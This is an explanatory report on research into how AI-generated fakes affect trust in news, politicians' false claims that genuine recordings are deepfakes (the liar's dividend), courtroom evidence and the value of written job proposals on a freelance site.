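The researchers also tracked the browsing and subscriptions of about 6,000 participants. In the three days after the quiz, those who had taken the AI version visited the newspaper's pages 2.5 per cent more than the others, or about one extra visit a day for every nine readers. The increase faded from the start. It was 0.085 visits a day over the first five days, 0.063 over the next five, and 0.033 by days 16 to 20, and only the first of these is clearly different from zero. It is therefore less accurate to describe the increase as lasting more than two weeks before tapering off, as Price (2025) does in *AI increases misinformation–and the value of trusted news*, an article for a publishers' trade body.

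The effect on subscriptions lasted longer than the effect on visits. After five months, about 41 in every 1,000 readers in the comparison group had cancelled, compared with about 29 in every 1,000 of those who took the AI quiz. Retention was a little over 1.1 percentage points higher in the quiz group (95 per cent interval from about 0.3 to 2.1). Oddly, this gap grew from month to month while the extra visits disappeared. Many people may think about cancelling only when a renewal comes up, so a decision made in March could show up in June.

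Campante and colleagues found little evidence that people made the extra visits because the AI quiz was more fun or made them curious about AI. The extra visits remained after the researchers excluded visits to other surveys, and readers didn't click on more articles about AI. Although the quiz increased visits, it had no detectable effect on how much people said they would pay for a subscription.

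### How trust can fall while demand rises

Campante and colleagues offer a simple model of how trust in an outlet can fall while its use rises. Readers want accurate information, but every outlet's reports contain some error, or noise, and the noisier an outlet is, the less readers want it. Fakes threaten to add the same amount of noise to every source, but a careful outlet can remove part of it by checking its material. Its reports are still less reliable than before, so readers are right to trust it less, but the alternatives have worsened more.

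Suppose a reader wants to know how many people attended a protest, and follows a careful newspaper and a social media feed. The noise in their reports, measured by the variance (the average squared error), is 1 for the newspaper and 2 for the feed. The most accurate estimate weights each source by one divided by its variance, which gives the newspaper 67 per cent of the weight. Fakes then add 2 to the feed's variance but only 0.5 to the newspaper's, because the newspaper removes three quarters of the extra noise. The variances become 1.5 for the newspaper and 4 for the feed, and the newspaper's weight rises to 73 per cent even though its reports are noisier than before.

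A newspaper only slightly better than the feed at dealing with fakes gains nothing. If it removed just a quarter of the extra noise, its variance would be 2.5 and its weight would fall to 62 per cent. With these numbers, it has to remove more than half of the extra noise for its weight to rise. Campante and colleagues likewise predict that demand will grow only for outlets that are trustworthy enough.

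The example also shows why some people might stop following the news. The information a source gives can be measured as one divided by its variance, and the amounts from the two sources add up. The total falls from 1.5 to 0.92, so the news gives this reader about 39 per cent less information than before. A person who already thought the news was barely worth the time would have a reason to stop, while a committed reader relies more on the careful newspaper.

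The German data show only the second of these reactions. About three quarters of the extra visits came from the heaviest quarter of readers, who averaged more than 11 visits a day. Light readers, who visited about once every three days, didn't change their habits.

### Why the result may not travel

About 94 per cent of the people who took the quizzes already subscribed to the newspaper. They rated it 2.91 out of 3 for trust, compared with 0.82 for *Bild*, so they already had an outlet they trusted long before the quiz. The experiment is therefore good evidence that doubt doesn't drive loyal readers away, but poor evidence that it brings in new ones. New readers matter most if the source reply is to hold for the public at large.

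Because the newspaper itself sent the quiz, readers who did badly may have concluded both that AI pictures are hard to spot and that their newspaper knows about the problem and is dealing with it. The second conclusion would make them more loyal, whatever the effect of the first. People who get a warning from a stranger, or make an embarrassing mistake on social media, learn only that AI pictures are hard to spot.

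If doubt about their own ability keeps readers loyal, the effect should be strongest among those who found the quiz hard. The estimates in *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025) fit this pattern but are weak evidence for it. Retention rose by 1.6 points in that group and by 0.7 points among the rest, and visits rose clearly only in the first group. The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance, and the experiment didn't randomly assign who found the quiz hard. The plan registered before the experiment also didn't specify the direction of such differences.

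In February 2026 the team surveyed another 1,683 people and found that the quiz had no effect on concern about misinformation or on trust in any outlet. The estimate for concern is precise enough to rule out a rise as large as the one in 2025. Campante and colleagues present this as a longer-run result, which would fit Levine's view that suspicion wears off. But they also label it a different sample, so it can't show that the original readers became less concerned. Trust in the newspaper averaged 2.997 out of 3 in this sample, so there was almost no doubt to measure.

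The team has also run a larger experiment with about 150,000 subscribers. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante and colleagues, 2025) describes three groups, which received an article with a quiz on how to spot deepfake videos, a different article, or no email. The team can use the last group to measure the effect of an email from the newspaper by itself. They had posted no results when they last updated the registration in October 2025. Since everyone in the experiment is a subscriber, it can't settle whether doubt attracts new readers either.

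### Dutch readers who didn't flock to journalism

Dobber and colleagues tested much the same idea on the general public. They expected that alarming coverage of generative AI would make people unsure what was true, and that people would then turn to journalism because journalists check facts. In June 2023 they gave each of 658 Dutch adults one of six short articles in the style of a well-known news site. The comparison article was about older workers. The other five were about generative AI: one was neutral, one was alarming, one stressed what society could lose, one stressed what it could gain, and one played down the danger.

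The alarming article lowered trust in journalism by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale (0.37 standard deviations), and the one about losses lowered it by 0.35 points (0.29 standard deviations). Both falls are several times larger than anything in the German table. The other three articles made no clear difference. None of the five made people more inclined to follow or pay for journalism.

These were the only two clear differences among about 30 comparisons (six outcomes for each of five articles), and chance alone would produce one or two. But both concern the same outcome and come from the two negative articles, so chance isn't the most natural explanation.

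The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Dutch experiment had about 110 people per article, so it can rule out a large shift towards journalism but would have missed any change in intentions smaller than about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale. A 2.5 per cent rise in visits is surely smaller than that. Both studies also found that making people think about AI fakes lowers their trust in professional news along with everything else.

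Dobber and colleagues suspect that many people don't clearly distinguish journalism from other content. In the terms of the German model, these people wouldn't believe that a newsroom removes any of the noise. The participants knew little about how newsrooms work. On average, they answered 2.1 of 6 true-or-false questions about journalism correctly, fewer than the 3 expected from guessing. But those who knew more reacted in much the same way, which counts against the explanation.

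### Trust and avoidance in whole populations

If fakes were sending large numbers of people towards trusted outlets, or away from news altogether, surveys that repeat the same questions every year might show it. The largest is the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report*, whose 2026 edition covered almost 100,000 people surveyed online in 48 markets. According to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* (2026), 37 per cent of them trust the news, down from 40 per cent in each of the previous three years and the lowest share since the series began in 2015. Trust fell in 29 markets, most sharply in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru.

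The share of people who sometimes or often avoid the news has also risen, from 29 per cent in 2017 to 38 per cent in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2025, according to earlier editions of the report. Most of that increase came before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and so before most people had any fluent generated content to doubt. People who avoid the news usually complain that it depresses them or wears them out.

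The longest American survey series shows a similar pattern in trust. Since 1972 the polling company Gallup has asked people how far they trust newspapers, television and radio to report the news "fully, accurately and fairly". According to Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S*, between 68 and 72 per cent said a great deal or a fair amount in the 1970s, and 53 per cent did in 1997. The share first fell to 32 per cent in 2016, according to Gallup's *Americans' Trust in Media Remains at Trend Low*, long before AI generators could write a passable news story. It was 40 per cent in 2020 and reached a record low of 28 per cent in 2025.

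Americans' trust in the media then rose. *U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026) reports that a third of Americans now trust the media, and that a sharp rise among Republicans accounts for most of the change. Video generators improved enormously that year, but politics explains the rise far better than technology does, since Republicans and Democrats see the same generators. Over a longer period, trust has fallen in both parties. *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) reports that Democrats' trust peaked at 76 per cent in 2018, during Donald Trump's first presidency, and is now 50 per cent, while Republicans' trust has fallen overall from 52 per cent in the late 1990s to 22 per cent.

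Low trust isn't unique to news either. Average confidence in American institutions has been below 30 per cent for five years running (Saad, 2026, *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*). Whatever is lowering that confidence presumably affects newspapers too.

The starting point of a series can also mislead. *Zurück zum Niveau vor der Pandemie* (Quiring, Ziegele and colleagues, 2024) reports a telephone survey of 1,200 Germans in late 2023, part of a study that has followed trust in the media for years. Trust had returned to its pre-pandemic level after reaching a record high during Covid. A graph starting in 2020 would show only the decline from that high, which ran through the release of ChatGPT.

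AI may still affect trust. If everyone had an experience like the German quiz, trust would fall by 0.09 standard deviations. Assuming that answers about trust follow a bell curve, this would lower a 40 per cent share to between 36 and 37 per cent, about the size of the latest fall in the Reuters figures. AI could therefore account for all of that fall or none of it, because ordinary political news moves these numbers by as much in a year. It is also hard to see why a technology available nearly everywhere would lower trust in 29 markets and not in the other 19.

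A flat trend is just as ambiguous, since AI might be lowering trust while something else raises it. But it does give some reason to doubt the larger claims. Dobber and colleagues report that between 50 and 55 per cent of Dutch people trust most news most of the time, a share that had been fairly stable since 2014. If one alarming article permanently lowered everyone's trust by 0.37 standard deviations, that share would drop below 40 per cent. Most Dutch people must have come across at least one such article by 2024. Unless something else raised trust by a similar amount, the effect in the experiment either wears off or doesn't happen in ordinary reading.

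Surveys about "the news" may also miss trust in particular sources. Jim Egan, lead author of the 2026 Reuters report, says people largely still trust the providers they know best. The German subscribers are an extreme case, but someone who rated their own newspaper as they did could still answer that most news can't be trusted. So the source reply could be right even if general trust is falling.

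People's actual news use fits less well with the idea that doubt sends them to trusted outlets. In 2026, for the first time, more people across the 48 markets got news from social media and video networks than from television or from news organisations' own sites and apps. More than half of those aged 18 to 24 have never regularly read a newspaper. Habit and convenience probably explain most of this, and the shift began well before convincing AI generators existed. But if doubt is also sending people back to outlets they trust, too few are returning to reverse the trend.

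## Do people escape blame by calling genuine evidence fake?

A politician caught on video can try to escape blame by calling the recording a deepfake. The benefit of making this false claim is known as the liar's dividend. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) summarises the largest experiments on whether the dividend exists.

Schiff and colleagues tested two ways a politician can benefit from calling genuine evidence fake. The first, which they call informational uncertainty, is to make people unsure what is true. Spain's foreign minister Alfonso Dastis did this in 2017, when he responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen fake photos. The second, oppositional rallying, is to rally supporters against an alleged smear. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, said his opponents had tried to spoil a public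 ceremony by releasing "phony" tapes of him insulting women and Black people. Experts confirmed that the tapes were genuine.

### The doubt that exists before anyone denies anything

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expresses the liar's dividend as the probability that a recording is fake even though it has passed whatever check the viewer or platform applies. This is the doubt that a guilty politician can exploit.

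In the bribery example, the dividend rises from 13 per cent with 9 fakes to 82 per cent with 270. A detector that caught nine in ten fakes but wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the genuine videos would cut the 82 per cent to 32 per cent.

On this account, the politician doesn't need to say anything. If denying carries no penalty, guilty and innocent people will both call a damaging video fake, so a careful viewer learns nothing from the denial and should already have discounted the video. An experiment that compares a denial with silence therefore measures whether the denial alerts people to the possibility of a fake, which they hadn't considered, or whether they take the politician's word for it.

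### Written stories and videos

Schiff and colleagues surveyed 15,287 American adults in five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians had said something offensive. Two of the politicians were from each party, and none was still in office. Most participants read a transcript, but in two experiments some watched the video. They then saw either no response or an invented one, in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. The politician added either that nobody can know what is true these days or that opponents were behind it.

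Falsely claiming that a written story was misinformation helped politicians keep support. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of people who had read the transcript and seen no response said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who read a claim of misinformation. Such claims mostly brought no clear gain when the evidence was on video. The table shows how much each claim raised a combined measure of support, in standard deviations, compared with no response.

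| What the politician claimed | Transcript, February 2021 | Transcript, November 2022 | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can know what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Opponents are behind it | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear gain | 0.14 |

People may find it harder to believe that a video is fake. But to believe the politician's denial of a video, people also had to accept that somebody had made a deepfake, whereas with a transcript they only had to accept that the story was untrue.

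Falsely calling a video fake helped in only one of four tests, which took place just after the American elections of November 2022. By then 8 per cent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22 per cent in the first experiment. False claims may therefore become more effective as awareness spreads, as Chesney and Citron predicted. But elections also strengthen party loyalty, and the two experiments recruited participants through different companies. A single result is too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

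The researchers expected rallying to work mainly on the politician's own party. It raised support by 0.28 standard deviations in that party, but also by 0.17 in the opposing party, whose members had no reason to want the politician cleared. This fits poorly with the idea that people use deepfakes merely as an excuse to reject what they dislike.

It is less clear whether the claims made people disbelieve the story. The last experiment asked whether the politician had said the words, and 44 per cent of people who saw no response thought so, compared with 35 or 36 per cent of those who read a false claim. Earlier experiments, which asked a vaguer question about believing the story, found no clear fall. Some people may have liked the politician more for fighting back but not changed their minds about what happened. Schiff and colleagues found no difference in trust in the media, which was already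 low, between people who read a false claim and people who saw no response.

The gain may also have little to do with fakes. In October 2021 the researchers gave 2,996 people an apology, a plain denial or a claim of misinformation in response to a written story. The claim of misinformation produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, but only 0.06 more than the plain denial, a difference that could be due to chance. Politicians denied scandals long before anyone could generate a video, and they may have gained almost as much by it. That would fit Simon, Altay and Mercier's view that the technology matters less than people suppose. Plain denials may instead work better now that people have fakes in mind, but the experiment could not test this.

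Schiff and colleagues also cropped the news banners out of the videos, so participants couldn't tell which outlet had shown them. If trust depends on sources, a denial should be less effective when viewers trust the broadcaster that showed the video, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Lying compared with apologising

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it premature to conclude that falsely calling a video fake doesn't work. Half of the videos in the American experiments were already somewhat familiar to participants, and people find familiar material easier to believe. So in early 2024 the researchers showed 182 people, recruited on German-language social media and a survey platform, genuine clips that few of them would know. The clips showed one of two American state politicians, Dade Phelan or Robin Comey, slurring a speech.

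Participants imagined seeing the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or said that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, Phelan scored 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology, and Comey scored 4.07 and 3.01. The gap is about one standard deviation, roughly ten times the gap between claiming misinformation and apologising in the American experiment. Trust in the media was the same in both groups.

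An apology confirms that the politician was drunk at work, so the gap could mean that the lie protected the politician's reputation or that the apology damaged it. Telling these apart would require a group that read no response, which Grohmann and colleagues acknowledge they did not have. Doubt about the video appears to explain the smaller part of the gap. In their analysis, only 0.20 of the lie's 1.22-point advantage over the apology came through participants' belief that somebody had manipulated the video. Still, a politician in this position often has to choose between lying and apologising, and the comparison is the right one for that choice.

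Participants rated the video from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided. Those who had read Phelan's apology, in which he accepted the video as genuine, still gave it an average rating of 4.09, close to undecided. The survey had defined deepfakes right before the question, which may have prompted some of this doubt.

In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (2023), Hameleers and Marquart showed 788 Dutch adults a genuine video of the European politician Frans Timmermans promoting the Green Deal, the European Union's climate programme. Some participants then read a fabricated fact-check that called the video a deepfake, and others read one that said its claims were inaccurate. The rest read nothing in the first survey. Some of this last group read one of the fact-checks in a second survey three days later, and the others, the control group, never read either.

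Both fact-checks made the video less credible, and the effect was still there after three days. Participants found the deepfake accusation harder to believe than the milder one, yet it reduced the video's credibility about as much. Support for the Green Deal didn't change. At first the fact-checks had the most effect on people who thought climate change was urgent, even though they had the least motive to reject the video.

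The accusation came from an apparent fact-checker, so the experiment shows that a false accusation can damage the credibility of genuine footage, but not that the person in the footage benefits from making one. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because only two of the three groups that had read nothing in the first survey rated the video clearly higher than the group that read the deepfake accusation.

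These experiments all date from early 2024 or earlier, so participants had seen little convincing generated video. If denials become more believable as fakes improve, the results for denials of video evidence are the most likely to be out of date.

### Denials outside the laboratory

On 12 March 2026 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave his first press briefing since the United States and Israel had attacked Iran. Social media users pointed to a frame in which his hand seemed to have six fingers and claimed that he was dead and the video was AI-generated. One post on X drew nearly five million views, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The video was genuine. Euronews (2026) reports that low-quality copies had distorted the light on his hand, and PolitiFact found that he had five fingers on each hand throughout.

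Speculation continued after the correction. Grok, the chatbot built into X, told users that the footage was AI-generated and cited the six fingers, which BOOM says undermined fact-checks that had already resolved the question. A few days later Netanyahu posted a video from a café in which he held up his hands, but the speculation still didn't stop. People were rejecting a genuine video because of an outdated clue, since Al-Monitor notes that advanced generators rarely produce extra fingers any more. Similarly, in March 2022 Ukraine's supporters dismissed a genuine video of Vladimir Putin because his hand appeared to glitch near a microphone.

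There is no good measure of how many people accepted the claim, despite the five million views. Netanyahu, like Ali Bongo in Gabon, was harmed by other people's false claims and did not lie himself. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) quotes its researcher Alberto Fittarelli as saying that "the risk cuts both ways". His colleagues had earlier found that an Israeli-backed campaign used AI-generated videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government.

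In July 2023, during Sudan's civil war, the politician Mubarak Ardol said that his leaked conversation with two other men was AI-generated. Investigations found that it was authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) classified 105 of the most-liked comments under Ardol's statement on X and found that 91.4 per cent distrusted his statement and 1.9 per cent believed it. One commenter told Ardol that he wasn't important enough for anyone to fake, and many thought that AI couldn't yet imitate the inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices in the recording.

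Another false claim in the same war was much more successful. Early in the fighting, supporters of the army said that Hemedti, who leads the rival Rapid Support Forces, had died and that every later video of him was fake. The Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports surveyed people about the rumour, and 47.4 per cent of the 378 who had since seen a video of him distrusted it or were unsure. Mohamed attributes such reactions mainly to what people wanted to be true, and a third of those surveyed said that news of Hemedti's death had made them happy. Few people had a similar wish to see Ardol cleared.

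The figures for the two men aren't strictly comparable. Popular opinions attract more likes, and people who quietly believed Ardol had no reason to comment, so 1.9 per cent is probably too low. His critics' best argument is also weaker now that listeners can barely tell a cloned voice from a human one.

A false denial is harder to expose when experts can vouch for only part of the evidence. Goldstein and Lohn (2024), in *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar’s Dividend*, describe an Indian politician who insisted in 2023 that embarrassing audio clips of him were AI-generated. Research teams agreed that at least one was authentic. Listeners could accept that finding and still doubt that the rest were real.

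### In court

Lawyers have tried the same denial. Goldstein and Lohn report that a lawyer for Guy Reffitt, whom prosecutors charged with bringing a handgun to the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, claimed that the evidence against him was deepfaked. A jury convicted him anyway. Tesla's lawyers argued that a court shouldn't use Elon Musk's past remarks about the safety of self-driving cars because they could be deepfakes, an argument that doesn't require anyone to say the remarks are fake.

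Doubt also helps a defendant more than it helps a politician. A voter who is 87 per cent sure that a video is genuine will probably believe it, but if the video is the only evidence in a trial, 87 per cent is a weak basis for finding someone guilty beyond reasonable doubt.

Jurors are unlikely to resolve such doubts by looking harder. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 genuine photographs like those people submit in civil disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts, and used six generators to make matching fakes. Each of 136 people without forensic training then judged ten genuine and ten generated pictures. They missed 34.6 per cent of the fakes and called 35.8 per cent of the genuine photographs fake, including 51.3 per cent of the genuine receipts. Nobody had claimed that any particular photograph was fake, so a lawyer who did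 would be addressing people already prone to doubt genuine ones. The slowest fifth of answers were right 60.6 per cent of the time and the fastest fifth 72.0 per cent, probably because people spend longest on the pictures they can't decide about.

Tan and colleagues tested whether four AI models that can interpret pictures could tell genuine photographs from fakes. The models never called a genuine photograph fake, but on average they caught only 5.9 per cent of the fakes from the hardest generator and called the rest genuine. If a photograph is equally likely to be genuine or a fake from that generator, a model's verdict that it is genuine raises the chance that it is from 50 per cent to only about 52 per cent. The verdict therefore does little to refute someone who falsely claims that a genuine photograph is fake.

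Courts can't dismiss every claim that evidence is fake, because some fabricated evidence does reach them. A California court rejected an AI-generated video that purported to show a real witness, and imposed sanctions over its submission.

*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) considers how the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and other grave offences, should handle objections that digital evidence may be AI-generated or AI-altered. Dashti calls these objections synthetic doubt. An objection can be worth making even if the judges reject it. Raising it takes one sentence, but answering it may require the original files, the platform's records and expert witnesses, and the delay may help the accused.

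Under the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the court may not require the accused to rebut the evidence. Judges therefore can't make a defendant prove that a video is fake. Dashti proposes three steps.

1. The party that offers a video explains where it came from and how people collected and stored it, in more detail if the case depends on it.
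2. The party that objects gives a specific reason to doubt this video, such as inconsistent metadata or an unexplained edit. It isn't enough to say that AI can fake videos, or that the file lacks a signed record of its origin.
3. The judges choose a response in proportion to the doubt. They might ask for the original file, hear an expert, give the video less weight or, exceptionally, exclude it.

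One objection is that the second step still puts a burden on the accused. Dashti answers that the accused has to point to a reason but doesn't have to prove anything, and that a failed challenge doesn't prove the video is genuine. The court already requires defendants to give notice of an alibi without requiring them to prove their innocence. The accused also has to show less when the prosecution holds the files that the defence would need to examine.

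The proposal has a weakness with war footage, where it matters most. Dashti accepts missing originals and unexplained compression as reasons for doubt. But as Dashti recognises, war footage has usually passed through messaging apps and been reposted many times, which strips out metadata and degrades the picture. A commander who falsely denies a genuine video will therefore often have a specific reason to offer, and the second step will do little to stop him.

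The judges would then have to rely on corroboration, for example by matching the video to a place, the weather, satellite images and witnesses' accounts. Such checks can restore much of the value as evidence that videos lose because of fakes. In the bribery example with 270 fakes, if the checks confirm every genuine video and wrongly confirm one fake in 50, the chance that a rumour is true rises from 18 to 92 per cent once its video passes.

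It is uncertain how the proposal would work in practice, because no chamber of the court has yet decided a fully developed objection of this kind. Dashti tests the proposal on a 2017 arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli, which relied on execution videos from social media. Al-Werfalli would have had to identify something wrong with those particular videos, not just say that execution videos can be faked.

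### Making a false denial a worse bet

Voters have no judge who can make someone justify calling a video fake. Goldstein and Lohn, in an essay for the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, argue that others can still make it less attractive to lie that a genuine video is fake. They treat the lie as a gamble that depends on how likely people are to believe it and what happens to the liar if caught.

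Suppose a politician would lose 20 points of support by admitting that a recording is genuine, 5 by denying it and being believed, and 30 by denying it and being exposed. Lying then loses less support on average if the chance of being believed is above 40 per cent. If exposure meant losing 40 points, the chance would have to be above 57 per cent. But if the recording were so damaging that admitting to it meant losing 28 points, and exposure still meant losing 30, any chance above 8 per cent would be enough.

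Goldstein and Lohn suggest ways to make people less likely to believe candidates who falsely call a genuine recording AI-generated, and to penalise candidates who are caught doing so. Recordings could carry signatures that show where they came from, and news organisations could explain in advance that candidates may falsely blame AI. Outlets should also take great care not to publish fakes, because each one makes it easier to dismiss the outlet's next genuine recording. As penalties, parties could pledge to withdraw support from candidates who lie in this way, and donors could commit to calling them out.

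They don't expect any one of these measures to achieve much. Partisans often excuse a lie from their own side. A candidate can also leave the denial to staff or anonymous supporters, or just remark that nobody knows what to trust. A proxy attracts less attention than the candidate would, but if somebody exposes the lie, the candidate can disown it.

Fact-checking has some experimental support. In one experiment by Schiff and colleagues, a false claim of misinformation raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, and a fact-check that rejected the claim eliminated the gain. The gain was so close to zero that this is weak evidence, and the experiment ensured that everyone in that group saw the fact-check. Without that guarantee, a correction can easily go unnoticed, as Netanyahu's case shows.

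Public education could make things worse if it only teaches people how good fakes have become, since Ternovski's warnings made people more suspicious of genuine clips. Goldstein and Lohn would rather teach people how the liar's dividend works, so that they don't automatically believe a denial. This seems a better lesson because it covers the denial as well as the video, but the experiments above didn't test it.

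Goldstein and Lohn also point out that a denial is more believable from someone with a good reputation, so the politicians with the most to lose from a genuine recording may be the most likely to get away with lying about it. Ardol's failure fits their prediction that denials from people with poor reputations are less believable, since about a sixth of the reasons commenters gave for distrusting him concerned his reputation.

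## What happened to hiring and reviewing when polished writing became cheap

A careful job application used to take effort, which made it a sign of an able applicant. Chatbots have removed most of that effort. A good reputation, which also makes a false denial easier to believe, now seems to count for more in job applications. The best evidence on how employers reacted comes from Freelancer.com, a website for short freelance jobs, which records whom employers contact and hire. Most of the experiments on fakes and warnings could only measure what people said they believed.

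### What a tailored proposal was worth

On Freelancer.com, an employer posts a job, and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site added its own tool that writes a proposal with one click. Employers can't see which freelancers have used it.

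Galdin and Silbert had an AI model score proposals on nine questions. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the freelancer had clearly read the job description, and four about general quality, such as grammar and a professional tone. The model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. The advantage came from tailoring the proposal to the job. Good grammar, a professional tone and a list of relevant skills made no clear difference to who was hired. So at least in this market, employers paid for signs that somebody had taken trouble over their particular job, rather than for correct, professional prose.

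Employers couldn't see how long a freelancer had spent on an application, but they had good reason to value a tailored proposal as a sign of it. Freelancers spent only about a minute and a half on an application on average, but the same freelancer wrote a more tailored proposal when he or she spent longer on it. Those who spent longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

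| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score (out of 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut equivalent to a proposal one standard deviation better | $26 | $15 |
| Price cut equivalent to a reputation score one standard deviation better | $28 | $46 |
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications from people never hired on the site | 13% | 21% |

The first three "after" figures cover jobs posted from late March 2024, and the last two cover everything after ChatGPT's release.

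Tailoring also stopped predicting good work. Among freelancers hired after ChatGPT's release, those with better-tailored proposals were no more likely than others to earn five stars. The time they spent on the application still predicted five stars almost as well as before, so diligent freelancers were still the better choice, but clients could no longer identify them by their proposals. When freelancers used the site's tool, the proposals that took longest scored lower.

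The scores in this market became more spread out, contrary to the common claim that AI makes all writing look the same. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they had less reason to care.

### A simulated market without the signal

These records don't show whether employers ended up hiring worse people, because nobody observes a freelancer's ability directly. Other things also changed after 2022, including the work employers wanted done. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT. They used each freelancer's price and the time spent on the application to estimate the freelancer's ability and cost of doing the job. They then removed the written proposals from the model, let freelancers choose new prices, and calculated whom employers would hire.

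In the simulation, the most able fifth of freelancers are hired 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Able freelancers lose partly because they tend to charge more. Without proposals, employers have little besides price to judge freelancers by, and a cheap freelancer looks as good as an expensive one. Freelancers who are both able and expensive do worst, with 24 per cent fewer jobs. Employers end up about as well off, since they get weaker workers but pay about 5 per cent less.

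Nobody has observed these changes in hiring. The simulation removes the signal completely, whereas the actual premium fell by about two fifths. It also leaves out interviews and trial jobs, which employers might use more if they learned nothing from proposals. In the records, the share of hires that went to the lowest bidder fell from 24 to 16 per cent, which seems to contradict the model, since that share should rise if price becomes decisive. But this isn't strong evidence against the model, because each job had twice as many bidders, so any one of them was less likely to win.

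The direction of the result is more believable than its size. The size depends on able freelancers being more expensive, and Galdin and Silbert estimate that the correlation between ability and cost is only 0.19. If able freelancers were cheaper, competition on price would still favor them, and losing proposals as a signal would matter much less.

### Letters written without the tool lost value too

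Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the arrival of the site's writing tool in April 2023. They used more than five million applications for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs, submitted over eight months, and measured tailoring by how closely the distinctive words in a cover letter matched those in the job description. Only members on more expensive plans could use the tool, so they could compare freelancers who had access to it with those who didn't.

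Freelancers who used the tool wrote letters that were far more tailored, by 1.3 standard deviations. Those who had previously written generic letters gained most. Access to the tool may also have raised a freelancer's chance of a callback (the employer opening a private chat), but that result didn't hold up under stricter checks.

Employers paid less attention to tailoring once the tool was available. Before then, a letter one standard deviation more tailored was associated with a callback rate about half a percentage point higher, on a site where roughly 7 in 100 applications got a callback. Afterwards the difference was about a quarter of a point, a fall of 52 per cent. The link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Most of the change came within a month, and it was larger among employers who had hired on the site before.

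The letters written without the tool are the most relevant to whether easily produced imitations make people doubt genuine work. Employers gave less weight to tailoring in these letters too, by 36 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for letters written with the tool. Some of these freelancers had probably used ChatGPT instead, but those who still wrote their own letters got less credit for the same work.

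Employers didn't become warier of applicants in general. They interviewed and hired for about the same share of jobs as before, jobs were completed as often, and wages didn't change. This fits the signalling model, in which employers get worse at telling strong applicants from weak ones but don't become more sceptical overall.

The 52 per cent figure has weaknesses because it compares the whole market before and after the tool, with no unaffected employers as a control group, and GPT-4 had come out only a month earlier. Even before the tool, tailoring accounted for less than a thirtieth of 1 per cent of the variation in callbacks, so employers lost a useful clue, though not their main one.

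### When AI makes writing more informative

Cheap writing doesn't have to hide talent. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, show that the effect depends on who gains most from the tool. In their model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of the sender's expertise, the boost the sender gets from AI, and some random noise. (It also includes effort, but in equilibrium everybody chooses the same amount.) An evaluator sees only the total. The share of the variation in expertise that the evaluator can recover from the pitches is

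(V + C)² / [V × (V + B + 2C + N)],

where V is the variance of expertise, B the variance of the AI boost, N the variance of the noise, and C the covariance between expertise and boost. C is positive if experts gain more from AI than novices do, and negative if novices gain more. Here are some invented numbers, with V, B and N all equal to 1.

| | C | Share of variation in expertise the evaluator can recover |
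|---|---|---|
| Nobody has AI | – | 50% |
| The boost is unrelated to expertise | 0 | 33% |
| Novices gain more | −0.5 | 13% |
| Experts gain more | 0.5 | 56% |

If AI improved every pitch by exactly the same amount, B and C would be zero and nothing would be lost, since the evaluator could subtract the boost. The damage comes from the evaluator not knowing how much of a good pitch's quality is due to the sender.

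Cowgill and colleagues give an example of experts gaining more. The science broadcaster Cleo Abram and a professional artist each made pictures with and without the image generator DALL·E, and 3,000 people rated them. DALL·E improved both people's pictures, but the artist's improved more because the artist knew which techniques and periods of art history to ask for.

In their own 2023 experiment, 343 people wrote pitches for jobs or start-up funding. Each wrote about one field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first alone and then with ChatGPT. Then 801 people with hiring or investing experience, who knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT, judged whether each writer had a background in the field. Their errors were 4 to 9 per cent higher for the ChatGPT pitches. This effect is modest, and the difference in average squared error, the plainest measure, was too small to detect.

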